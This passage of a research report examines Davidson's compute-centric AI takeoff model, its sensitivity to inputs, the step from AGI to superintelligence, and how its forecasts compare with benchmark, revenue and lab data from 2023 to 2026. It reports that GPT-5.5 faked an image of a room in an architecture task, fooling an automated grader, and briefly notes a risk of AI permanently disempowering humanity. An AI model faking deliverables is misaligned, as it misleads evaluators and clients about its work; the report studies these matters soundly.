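| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

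The doubling times for software and chips seem to change very little between ten and five years before full automation, then fall sharply. Davidson considers the growth in output too fast, because the model assumes that AI is deployed as soon as it is ready. The chip figures are also hard to believe. A doubling about every four months leaves no time to build a factory, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from better designs that existing factories could make.

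### Why the interval for research tasks is longer

In every column of the table, AI research takes longer than the wider economy to go from 20 to 100 percent automation, even though it is supposed to be easier to automate. This is because AI reaches 20 percent of research tasks earlier, when it is adding little to research and progress is still slow. Much of that slow period is over by the time AI could readily automate 20 percent of the economy.

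The arithmetic used above for the factor of 2.5 gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose AI can do 40 percent of research tasks when it can do 20 percent of tasks in the economy. Going from 20 to 40 percent of research tasks takes 44 percent of the research interval, and all of that time passes before the economy's interval begins. If both intervals ended together, the economy's would be 56 percent as long as the one for research. In the main Monte Carlo run, the ratio of the medians is 67 percent, which leaves some time for the economy to catch up after research is fully automated.

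The two medians, 2.9 and 4.3 years, come from the same simulations. The 4.3-year median is the relevant one for estimating how much warning there will be after AI begins to contribute seriously to its own development.

### What Davidson changes by hand

Davidson's own estimate of takeoff time has almost the same median as the simulation's but longer tails on both sides. He adds about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mainly because capabilities might jump, whereas the model assumes they improve smoothly with compute and research. He sees about a 6 percent chance of a jump, somewhere around the human range, equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. AI could then cross even a large gap at once.

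Davidson also makes takeoff about 30 percent longer to allow for gathering data and for delays in deploying AI and moving people to new work. In the simulation, anyone whose task AI takes over moves immediately to another one, so there is no unemployment until AI can do everything. He thinks this is reasonable for a coding assistant that does part of a programmer's job but wrong for AI that replaces a whole occupation, such as truck driving. He does not expect modeling job loss more realistically to change the forecast much, because automation speeds up takeoff mainly through AI research, where he thinks whole jobs are less likely to disappear at once.

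Neither adjustment covers a deliberate slowdown. His figures include ordinary testing and gradual release, but not delays such as developers holding back a system for more than six months because they fear a catastrophe.

### Which inputs matter most

To find out which assumptions drive the forecast, Davidson and Epoch AI moved one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value and left the others alone. For takeoff speed, he ranks the most important inputs in this order:

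1. the effective compute needed to train AGI;
2. the effective FLOP gap;
3. crowding in research;
4. the returns to software research;
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the general economy;
6. how strongly the cognitive tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research;
7. how far extra thinking time can make up for a smaller training run.

An AI system that produces many answers and picks the best one can match a larger system that answers once. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. By the time the world could train an AGI, it would have enough chips to run trillions of them. Davidson thinks developers could use some of that surplus to reach full automation with a training run 1 to 3 orders of magnitude smaller. Including this effect in the best-guess scenario brings full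 automation forward by about five years.

The growth rates of investment are not on the list, though they rest on some of the weakest evidence in the model. Four of the seven inputs concern how research responds to effort or automation, so better evidence about research would narrow the forecast more than better evidence about budgets.

Epoch AI reasonably calls this sensitivity analysis "superficial". An input's rank depends partly on how wide a range its author gave it. Varying one input at a time also misses the effects of combinations, and the fastest takeoffs depend on having both a small gap and unused chips.

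### Why a wider gap can bring AGI sooner

If the compute needed to train AGI stays the same, a wider gap between that and the compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks makes takeoff slower but AGI earlier. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson reports that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years, so the date at which AI could readily automate 20 percent of tasks comes five years later.

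If the requirement for AGI is fixed, widening the gap moves its starting point earlier. Suppose AGI takes $10^{36}$ effective FLOP. A gap of 4 OOMs puts the automation of 20 percent of tasks at $10^{32}$, while a gap of 6 puts it at $10^{30}$, so AI starts to speed up research and attract investment when training runs are a hundred times smaller. This reasoning is sound, but it does not apply to someone who widens the gap because the hardest tasks now seem harder. That person should raise the requirement for AGI and leave the 20 percent point where it was.

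The model handles that second change badly, because widening the gap to make the hardest tasks harder also makes the easiest tasks easier. Its code divides the gap into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and uses the same step size to place the thresholds below 20 percent. The thresholds for 10 percent of tasks, 5 percent of tasks and the first task lie 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 steps below the 20 percent threshold. If a user raises the requirement for AGI from $10^{36}$ to $10^{39}$ and the gap from 4 to 7 OOMs, the 20 percent threshold stays at $10^{32}$, but each step grows from 0.57 to 1 OOM. The 5 percent threshold therefore falls from about $10^{30.6}$ to $10^{29.5}$, and wake-up, which occurs at 6 percent, comes about two and a half years earlier.

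This is an artefact of the code, though the choice behind it is defensible. If tasks turn out to be similar in difficulty above the 20 percent point, they may well be similar below it too. That assumption is reasonable when a user is unsure how much tasks vary in general, but not when the new evidence concerns only the hardest tasks. The shared step also conflicts with Davidson's own view. It makes the distance from the first task to 20 percent half as large as the main gap from 20 to 100 percent, whereas he expects the distance from about 1 to 20 percent to be at least roughly as large as that gap.

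A critic of the model rewrote the code so that the thresholds below 20 percent no longer depend on the gap. With AGI at $10^{39}$ and a gap of 7 orders of magnitude, takeoff then lasts 11 years instead of about 8.6. The easy tasks account for only part of the difference, because the rewrite also moves the threshold for half of all tasks from $10^{35}$ to about $10^{36.7}$. The two versions nearly agree at Davidson's best guesses, so his five-year scenario does not depend on this artefact of the original code. The Monte Carlo results are more likely to be affected, because every run draws a different gap.

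Slow takeoff goes with early AGI in the model when a user widens the gap and changes nothing else. The link may not hold in reality, because whatever makes the gap wide may also change other inputs. For example, if the later tasks are hard to automate because they depend closely on human work, the tasks left to people would probably also hold back research more. Widening the gap to 7 OOMs, lowering $\rho$ in research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of longer thinking time produces a slower takeoff and a later AGI, with the training requirement still at $10^{36}$.

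The same caution applies to Davidson's claim that takeoff will not last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He found it hard to get a longer takeoff from the model unless training AGI required at least $10^{38}$ FLOP. But the model has no input for data, and it assumes that investment will not collapse once the world recognizes AI's potential. If the easiest fifth of tasks needed only text from the internet and the rest needed data that nobody had collected, progress could stall and investors could leave, even if developers could get enough compute for AGI.

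## What the 2023 model implies after full automation

Davidson's three-year forecast ends when AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks. He guesses that, unless people deliberately slow down, the next interval, from AGI to superintelligence, will last less than a year. People would have only that long to adjust to somewhat superhuman AI before vastly superhuman AI arrives. The danger could begin before superintelligence, since he thinks AI able to do all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

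The Full Takeoff Model only partly supports this guess. It calculates how fast chips and algorithms improve around the time of full automation, but it does not measure superhuman ability.

### How AGI speeds up software research

Human researchers already double the efficiency of AI algorithms about once a year. By the time anyone trains an AGI, developers should have enough chips to run enough copies to increase the cognitive labour in software research more than tenfold. If progress speeds up in proportion, a doubling that took a year would take about five weeks. AGIs would also need no sleep or leisure, outperform people in some areas and perhaps think much faster. Davidson therefore expects the first doubling to take a month or less.

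A yearly doubling of software efficiency is faster than in his own 2023 model, where human research doubles it every 2.2 years after wake-up. Starting from that slower rate, the first doubling would take more than two and a half months with ten times the labour, and shortening it to one month would require 26 times the labour.

A rough example suggests that labour could grow by far more than that. Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers now double software efficiency every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that a doubling will require 100 times as much work when AGI arrives, or 4 million researcher-years, because people will already have found the easier improvements. Suppose AGI takes $10^{32}$ effective FLOP to train over four months, and developers then use a tenth of the same computing power for software research. They can then run about 100 million AGIs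 at $10^{16}$ FLOP per second each. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives two weeks, though Davidson allows about a month.

The division assumes that 100 million researchers never duplicate one another's work. They outnumber the 20,000 people by 5,000 to one, but if doubling the pace of research takes four times the staff, they increase the pace only about 70-fold. With research 100 times harder, the first doubling would then take nearly three years. Running fewer AGIs at higher speed would reduce the duplication. If the same chips ran a million AGIs at 100 times human speed, the first doubling would take three to four months under the same staffing assumption, provided the AGIs didn't have to wait for experiments.

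One doubling is probably not enough for superintelligence, so the pace of later doublings matters too. Davidson puts the probability at about 65 percent that doublings would keep getting shorter until AI's total cognitive output had risen by several OOMs. For doublings to keep getting shorter, returns to software research must be above 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month and there is no crowding. If returns are 1.25, Davidson's estimate, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the one before, and software improves by 4 OOMs in six and a half months. If returns are exactly 1, the same improvement takes 13 months. If they are 0.83, Epoch AI's figure for the chess engine Stockfish, it takes three years. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models this loop separately and includes a limit on how efficient software can become.

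### What could slow the first year

Davidson names several conditions that would slow software progress. For example, research may have become much harder by the time AGI arrives. He guesses that the difficulty will have increased a hundredfold, but a thousandfold increase would lengthen the two-week doubling time to about five months.

A second obstacle is the compute that experiments require. More researchers produce more ideas, but the number of chips available to test them stays the same. If most improvements require a large test, the wait for chips limits how fast software improves, and AGIs can shorten that wait only by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones.

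Training runs that last months cause a further delay, because a better algorithm produces a better AI only once someone trains a system with it. Developers can shorten a run by making it smaller. A one-month run on the same chips does a quarter of the computation of a four-month run, which reduces effective compute by 0.6 OOMs. Two doublings of software efficiency make up for that reduction. Long runs would therefore slow progress without stopping it. The simulation leaves this delay out.

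Finally, there may be too few copies. Davidson sees this risk when the training requirement is below $10^{28}$ FLOP. Under his example's assumptions, an AGI that took $10^{28}$ FLOP to train would leave enough computing power for only 10,000 AGIs in software research, half the number of human researchers. But this assumes that the computing power needed to run each AGI is fixed. If the training requirement were low because a smaller model was sufficient, each copy would also need less computing power to run. By his rule that training computation rises with the square of model size, a requirement 10,000 times lower means a model 100 times smaller, so the same computing power would run a million copies instead of 10,000.

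Davidson expects that developers could build superintelligence within a year despite these barriers. The further AI has to improve, the less delay that timeline allows. If the barriers stretched each doubling to six months, software would improve by only 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the year.

### Growth in effective compute around full automation

One year before full automation, the simulation's median doubling times are 0.2 years for software, 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar and 0.7 years for world output. If these rates held for a year, software would improve by 1.5 OOMs (five doublings) and FLOP per dollar by 1 OOM. A developer who replaced every chip without spending more would then have about 300 times as much effective compute, a gain of 2.5 OOMs. World output would grow 2.7-fold, so a training budget that stayed a constant share of it would add another 0.4 OOMs.

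These figures are rough. Rounding in the two doubling times alone allows anything from 2.1 to 3.2 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The two medians are separate statistics, so they may not occur together in any single run. Assuming a constant rate also probably understates growth in the simulation, where the software curve becomes almost vertical as AGI approaches.

Better chips help only as developers buy them, whereas a better algorithm works on every chip already installed. Suppose a developer spends half as much on new chips as its existing chips cost, spread evenly over a year in which FLOP per dollar rises tenfold. On average, each dollar buys about four times as much computation as it did for the old chips. The developer ends the year with about three times its original computing power, a gain of 0.5 OOMs, even though FLOP per dollar rose by 1 OOM.

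The simulation also allows a year for new designs to reach production, so chips made in the first year after full automation come from research done before it. Davidson expects that research to have sped up already, because AI could automate much of chip design years before AGI. AI could also get more chips out of existing factories and help build new ones faster. But chip research may have become harder or may depend on slow physical experiments, and companies may not have deployed the earlier AI in time for it to have much effect.

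### Turning orders of magnitude into superhuman ability

The model's scale of ability ends at 100 percent of tasks. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, $10^{36}$ effective FLOP is enough to automate every cognitive task, and a system trained with $10^{40}$ also scores 100 percent. The extra compute can raise output and speed up research, but the model cannot represent an AI that does a task better than any person could. Davidson acknowledges that his framework can predict when AI produces more cognitive output than 10 billion people, but not when it becomes superhuman at persuasion or deception.

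A forecast of superintelligence therefore needs an extra assumption about how much ability each order of magnitude (OOM) adds beyond the human level. Davidson bases one on a comparison with human brains. A model ten times larger would gain about 110 IQ points and take 100 times as much computation to train, so each OOM of training computation would add about 55 points. A year's gain of 2.5 OOMs would add almost 140 points, or twice that if training computation rose only in proportion to model size.

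Davidson assigned an IQ of 155 to AI that can do all tasks, which would put its IQ above 290 a year later. A score that high has no clear meaning, because IQ ranks people against one another and the highest score expected among eight billion people is about 195. The brain studies also contain no information about minds far outside the human range.

Another yardstick is the gap of 4 OOMs in training compute between AI that can do the easiest fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them. If training with 10,000 times the compute required for the easy tasks makes AI vastly superhuman at them, another 4 OOMs might make it vastly superhuman at the hardest ones. The model can't be used to test that condition, because it represents only whether AI can do a task, not how well. A gain of 2.5 OOMs is five eighths of this gap. It is also about the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3, which was a large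 improvement, but few people would call it a change from human to vastly superhuman.

The board game Go at least has a rating scale that continues past the best human. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that each doubling of training computation raised AlphaGo's Elo rating by 300 to 700 points. A 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each one lost, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. If the same rate applied further up, 2.5 OOMs would add 2,500 to 5,800 points. An AI that started the year equal to the best player would then end it roughly as far above that player as the player is above the amateur, or further. But Go is one game with fixed rules and a clear winner, and an AI learning to run a company gets much slower and less reliable feedback.

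The table shows how long different distances would take at constant rates. The last column uses one software doubling a month, the upper end of Davidson's estimate for the first doubling, and leaves out chips.

| Distance from AGI to superintelligence | Software at 1.5 OOMs a year | Software and fully replaced chips at 2.5 OOMs a year | Software doubling monthly, 3.6 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
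| 1 OOM | 8 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 2 OOMs | 16 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 4 OOMs | 2.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 8 OOMs | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

Davidson's claim holds at all three rates if superintelligence is 1 OOM beyond AGI, but at 4 OOMs it holds only if progress keeps accelerating after AGI. The evidence for this distance is even weaker than for the gap between 20 and 100 percent automation, which Davidson could narrow only to between 1 and 8 OOMs.

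The starting point also adds some uncertainty. Davidson measures from an AGI that can do every task without extra thinking time. Developers might reach full automation with a training run 1 to 3 OOMs smaller by giving the AI more time to think. At 2.5 OOMs a year, they would then need another 5 to 14 months to reach Davidson's starting point.

### More copies and better minds

Under Davidson's best guesses, a four-month training run of $10^{36}$ effective FLOP uses about $10^{29}$ FLOP per second, which is enough computing power to run 10 trillion AGIs, or more than a thousand for every person alive. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* suggests a figure closer to 1 billion, which the same arithmetic gives for a training requirement of $10^{32}$. Both figures depend on better algorithms reducing the compute needed to run AI by as much as they reduce the compute needed to train it.

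The *Takeoff speeds report* treats 10 billion AGIs as the point where AI's collective cognitive abilities significantly exceed humanity's, because AGIs can run faster than people, spend less time in education and retirement, and use smaller models for easy work. AI would pass this point as soon as AGI existed if 10 trillion copies could run then, but would need another order of magnitude of computing power or efficiency if only 1 billion could.

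A workforce of that size could do far more than humanity even if none of its members were smarter than a human professional. Extra copies help most when answers are easier to check than to produce. For example, ten thousand programmers can each try to fix a bug, and a test will show which attempt worked. Extra copies help much less when good answers are hard to recognise. A thousand average chess players can list every legal move, but they will still have trouble picking the best one.

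This difference does not show up in the report's unit for cognitive output, which is the number of remote human workers it would take to add the same value. If AI made a discovery that no number of people could make, that discovery could not be measured in this unit.

AGI in the model can be many specialised systems that can do all tasks between them, even if none is as general as a person. Davidson thinks the framework fits this case best. He expects a unified system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks to follow very soon, but the model does not derive this. The copies could help by doing the research needed to train a better system. Their number therefore matters mainly for the speed of research, and crowding and slow experiments limit what even 10 trillion of them can add.

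### The 2025 rerun of the model

The 2025 rerun of the simulation lowers the AGI requirement to about $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP and starts from newer trends, in which effective compute grows about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Together these changes move full automation to the late 2020s. In the rerun, growth after full automation is much faster than the constant rates above.

In the two years around full automation, the effective compute of the largest models rises by about 10 OOMs, compared with 5 OOMs in the preceding six years. Algorithms contribute 6 to 7 OOMs and chip efficiency about 4. About 7.5 of the 10 OOMs come in the year after full automation. The rerun's author therefore describes most of this growth as the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which they expect to take one to two years.

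If effective compute grew by 7.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in a year, it would matter much less how we measure the distance to superintelligence. That is almost twice as many OOMs as the gap between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do 100 percent, and three times as many as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Superintelligence would arrive after the first year only if the distance to it were near the top of Davidson's range.

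The rerun is weak evidence that growth would be this fast, because it uses the same equations as the original and keeps the returns to software research at 1.25. In the rerun, chips also become about 10,000 times more cost-effective in two years, which would require factories to adopt new designs extraordinarily fast.

Growth is still very fast if we leave out chips. If three quarters of the software gain also came after full automation, algorithms alone would add about 5 OOMs in that year, or one doubling every three weeks. Algorithms would improve about 40-fold during a four-month training run, so each new system would be far behind the latest research when it finished training.

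## The 2023 model set against events from 2023 to 2026

Davidson chose most of his inputs in 2022 and early 2023. Many of them are growth rates, and by late 2026 there were enough data to show that nearly all of these rates were too low.

### Growth rates, assumed and measured

The table converts Davidson's continuous rates into yearly multiples. The 1.9 for training compute is the 2.5 for effective compute divided by the 1.3 for software.

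| Quantity | Assumed growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3× (doubling every 2.5 years) | About 3×, disputed |
| Training compute of the largest runs | About 1.9× before wake-up | 5× since 2020 |
| Effective compute of the largest runs | 2.5× before wake-up, about 5× after | About 12× |
| Spending on the largest runs | 2.6× after wake-up | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3× | 1.49× since 2023 |
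| World output | 1.03× without AI | About 1.03× |

The figures for training compute, spending and chips come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 for the yearly growth factor in training compute. The 12-fold growth in effective compute comes from the 2025 rerun of the model, which multiplied an earlier Epoch AI estimate of training compute growth, 4 to 5 times a year, by a threefold yearly gain in software. Using the newer figure for training compute would give 15-fold growth.

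The compute used in individual training runs has grown at a similar pace. The largest known run in July 2022 used about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Three years later, xAI's Grok 4 used about $5 \times 10^{26}$, the most that Epoch AI has recorded for any model. The largest run therefore grew about 5.5-fold a year. If software also improved threefold each year, effective compute rose by 3.7 OOMs in three years, which would take nine years at the model's rate of 2.5-fold a year. If software improved only 1.5-fold a year, the rerun's pessimistic figure, the three years would still equal about seven years of the model's growth.

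Software progress is the least certain part of this. Davidson deliberately assumed slower progress than most measurements showed, and he estimated that assuming faster progress would bring AGI forward by two to five years. A threefold yearly gain means a doubling in under eight months. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* proposes a far higher rate. One commenter on the post considers threefold too low but also thinks the post's method overestimates progress, because it measures how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls.

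Catch-up progress is also an imperfect measure of progress at the frontier, which the takeoff model requires. Suppose a developer trains a small AI model on the answers of a large one, and the small model then matches last year's best system at a fiftieth of the cost. The best system in the world may still be no better than before. A 60-fold rate of catch-up could therefore occur alongside much slower progress at the frontier.

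Spending grew faster before any clear wake-up than Davidson expected after it. He assumed wake-up would come when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, but developers evidently raised spending without waiting for proof that it could. According to the rerun, wake-up in Davidson's sense had not yet happened by early 2025, because he had in mind trillions of dollars of spending across the whole supply chain, and companies had announced only hundreds of billions, mostly for AI chips.

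The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, their share of new chips must double every year, or the runs must last longer. Once that share reaches its limit, fivefold growth cannot continue unless chip production grows much faster.

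The measured gain in chip performance per dollar covers too short a period to support firm conclusions. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending, so the average gain depends heavily on that one change of chip generation.

New flagship models do not always use more training computation than their predecessors. OpenAI's GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025, but probably took less computation to train. This gain can count as software progress in the 2023 takeoff model, but "software" then covers any improvement that physical computation does not explain.

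World output has grown at about its usual rate since 2023, but this is a weak test of the model. By Davidson's estimate, automating 1 percent of cognitive tasks adds about $0.5 trillion a year, or half a percent of world output. Even if AI had automated 5 percent of these tasks in three years, annual growth would have risen by less than one percentage point.

### The training requirement after three years of data

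Faster growth in effective compute brings full automation closer only if Davidson's estimate of the compute required still holds. His best guess of $10^{36}$ FLOP now looks doubtful, at least when combined with a gap of 4 OOMs. Grok 4's $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, multiplied by three years of software gains at threefold a year, comes to about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ effective FLOP in 2022 units. In the best-guess scenario, AI cannot automate the first task until $10^{30}$. Counting software gains from 2020 raises Grok 4's figure ninefold, to about $1.2 \times 10^{29}$, which is still below that threshold. The scenario therefore implies that AI in mid-2025 could not readily automate any task, which is hard to reconcile with its usefulness to programmers.

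This can be repaired in two ways, with opposite consequences for takeoff. The rerun lowers the requirement for AGI. It assumes that the best systems of late 2024, at about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then adds the roughly five OOMs that separate this from full automation in Davidson's model, which gives $2 \times 10^{32}$. The other repair keeps AGI at $10^{36}$ and lowers the thresholds for the easy tasks. This makes the gap between partial and full automation wider than 4 OOMs, so crossing it takes longer. Early success at easy tasks fits both repairs equally well, so only progress on harder tasks can decide between them.

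### Whether AI has reached 20 percent of tasks

Davidson's three-year period starts at 20 percent, and the most direct evidence on whether AI has reached that level comes from paid remote work. For the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected finished freelance projects and gave the same briefs and files to AI agents. Human evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the sample was 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

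When the researchers published the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Some of the sixfold rise comes from a better setup. The spending limit per project rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent now criticised each draft until it approved it or the money ran out.

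The 15.8 percent score and Davidson's starting threshold measure different things, although the numbers are close. The benchmark leaves out work that involves dealing with clients or waiting months for results, which AI would probably do worse on. Davidson also requires automation to be profitable. If each attempt cost the full $150 and 15.8 percent succeeded, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the $633 a freelancer earned for the average project. A client who knew in advance which projects suited the AI would pay much less.

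However, the benchmark scores whole projects, while Davidson counts tasks. If a project has ten steps and an AI has an independent 83 percent chance of doing each one well enough, it would complete only about 16 percent of such projects. It might still be able to take over a large share of the steps if people could easily find and fix its mistakes.

Scores on office work are much higher. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States, and its tasks take an expert seven hours on average. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two unlabeled deliverables, one from a person and one from an AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reported that, at launch, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of these comparisons and GPT-5 38.8 percent. In later results, the best model won or tied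 about 74 percent.

Before a GDPval task begins, someone has already done part of the work by deciding what the client needs and collecting the files, so the 74 percent figure isn't the share of tasks AI could readily automate. If it were, the transition from partial to full automation would be nearly over. OpenAI acknowledges that the test gives a model one attempt, without the chance to build up context or improve a draft. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are so well defined. The same caution applies to business software. GPT-6 Astra scored 69 percent on a test of business workflows that Artificial Analysis (2026) ran, but someone has to specify a workflow before it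 can be included in a test.

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures a system's "time horizon", the length of task, by the time a skilled person needs, that the system completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tasks can measure. If that horizon applied to all remote work, such a system would complete at least half of the median-length projects in the Center for AI Safety's test of freelance work, far above the best score so far. The Center found that AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer. AI finished some coding and digital art in minutes, but failed at work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. METR's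 tasks mostly involve software, so its horizons measure progress in programming rather than the share of the economy that AI could automate.

Automated graders can inflate benchmark scores further. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and set its threshold so that its scores for earlier models matched those of human graders. The judge passed newer models far too often, giving GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9 percent instead of 6.3 percent and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8 percent instead of 8.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room that its 3D model did not show. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are bad at operating 3D software.

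### Revenue, adoption and chips

The share looks far smaller when measured by AI revenue. In September 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at almost $70 billion a year. Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). The two add up to about $135 billion, or 0.27 percent of cognitive tasks by Davidson's measure. The share could be higher, since customers may gain several times what they pay and other companies also sell AI, but 20 percent of tasks would be worth $10 trillion a year, about 74 times the two companies' combined revenue.

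Adoption has also been gradual. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) cites a Census survey in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. A firm counts as a user even if it uses AI for one small purpose, so this share does not measure how much work AI does. Job losses are visible but small. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites a count of more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (November 2026) found that AI-related projects on Upwork, the source of the benchmark's projects, had larger budgets and more hours, so some clients are buying new combinations of human and AI work.

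These figures understate what AI could do, because AI can be capable of automating a task long before any firm uses it to do so. Capability can also jump with a single new model, as the score did with Fable 5, while contracts, staff training and regulation take years to adjust.

Davidson also requires that there be enough chips to replace everyone who does a task, which benchmarks don't measure. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. If an AGI needs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second, as Davidson guesses, that data centre could run 150,000 copies. After four years of threefold software gains, it could run about 12 million, if those gains also reduce the computation needed to run AI. Working around the clock, the 12 million copies could replace about 50 million people. A fifth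 of the world's work is equivalent to about 700 million workers, so replacing them would take 14 such data centres running nothing else. Easy tasks probably need less computation than an AGI does, but if AI becomes capable of 20 percent of tasks this decade, a shortage of chips is more likely than in Davidson's best-guess scenario.

The true share in late 2026 is probably between 1 and 20 percent. A share under 1 percent would be hard to reconcile with AI completing a sixth of a varied set of freelance projects. A share of 20 percent would mean that businesses had so far bought only a small fraction of the automation that would already be profitable. That is possible, since organisations are slow, but the high cost of failed attempts and the narrowness of the tests make a lower figure more likely. If the share is below 20 percent, Davidson's three years have not begun.

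### AI research tasks

AI research may already be more than 20 percent automated, though most of the evidence comes from companies' reports about their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, but writing code is only one part of research, and the part AI does best. A September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development gave a figure closer to Davidson's measure. It reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February.

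Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. If those ratings were inflated as much as those of the Center for AI Safety's automated judge, the true figure would be about 10 percent. Nobody has shown that they are, but the possibility leaves the 20 percent mark in doubt. The share of work that Claude leads also differs from the share that Anthropic could hand over completely. Some tasks may need a person for only a few minutes, but AI cannot yet automate them if it can't do the person's part.

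OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, also by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. In *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

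A small independent test had less favourable results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a percentage, but they fit a pattern in which AI has taken over much of the engineering in AI research and much less of the judgement about what a result shows.

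The rerun's author suggests gauging how much of a researcher's job AI can do by asking what researchers would pay for it, which avoids both benchmarks and ratings. Someone who earns $500,000 a year should be willing to pay roughly $400 a month for AI that does 1 percent of the job, and over $8,000 a month for AI that does 20 percent. The laboratories know how much computation their researchers use for such work, so they could publish a figure that outsiders would find easier to interpret than the share of research "led" by AI.

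### How the 2025 rerun has fared

The rerun changed two inputs, and each had a large effect on the date of full automation.

| Version of the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original interactive settings | 2040 |
| Newer growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower AGI requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The author then worked out scenarios in a separate spreadsheet without the model's feedback loops. The central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026, and the conservative one around 2035. The author's average is about 2030.

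In the central scenario, AI can automate about 10 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20 percent or more by the end of 2026. In Anthropic's series, Claude led less than 1 percent of research in February 2026, so by that measure the first forecast would be clearly wrong. The second would have come true four months early, since Claude led 26 percent in August. But leading work is a stricter standard than being able to readily automate it, and the first forecast may have been right by the looser standard. The second is plausible but unproven, because the 26 percent figure is hard to interpret.

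Other parts of the central scenario are easier to check. In it, the revenue of frontier AI companies grows 3- to 10-fold in 2025. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $6 billion to over $20 billion (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026), near the bottom of that range. The rerun also includes a 2025 model trained with about ten times the compute of GPT-4, or $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which Grok 4 exceeded. For 2026, its author expected mass layoffs in certain industries that companies would directly attribute to AI, and 100,000 job cuts in six months fulfil that prediction only partly at most.

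The aggressive scenario has failed. It had AI automating more than a third of research tasks in 2025 and everything by the end of 2026, and an accompanying forecast had revenue growing at least tenfold in 2025. The conservative scenario looks too slow, since it has the growth of training compute falling towards 1.5-fold a year and AI making little difference to research until the early 2030s. The central scenario has the best record of the three so far, but it is only about a year and a half old and its boldest predictions are for 2027 and 2028.

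### The start date and the three-year span

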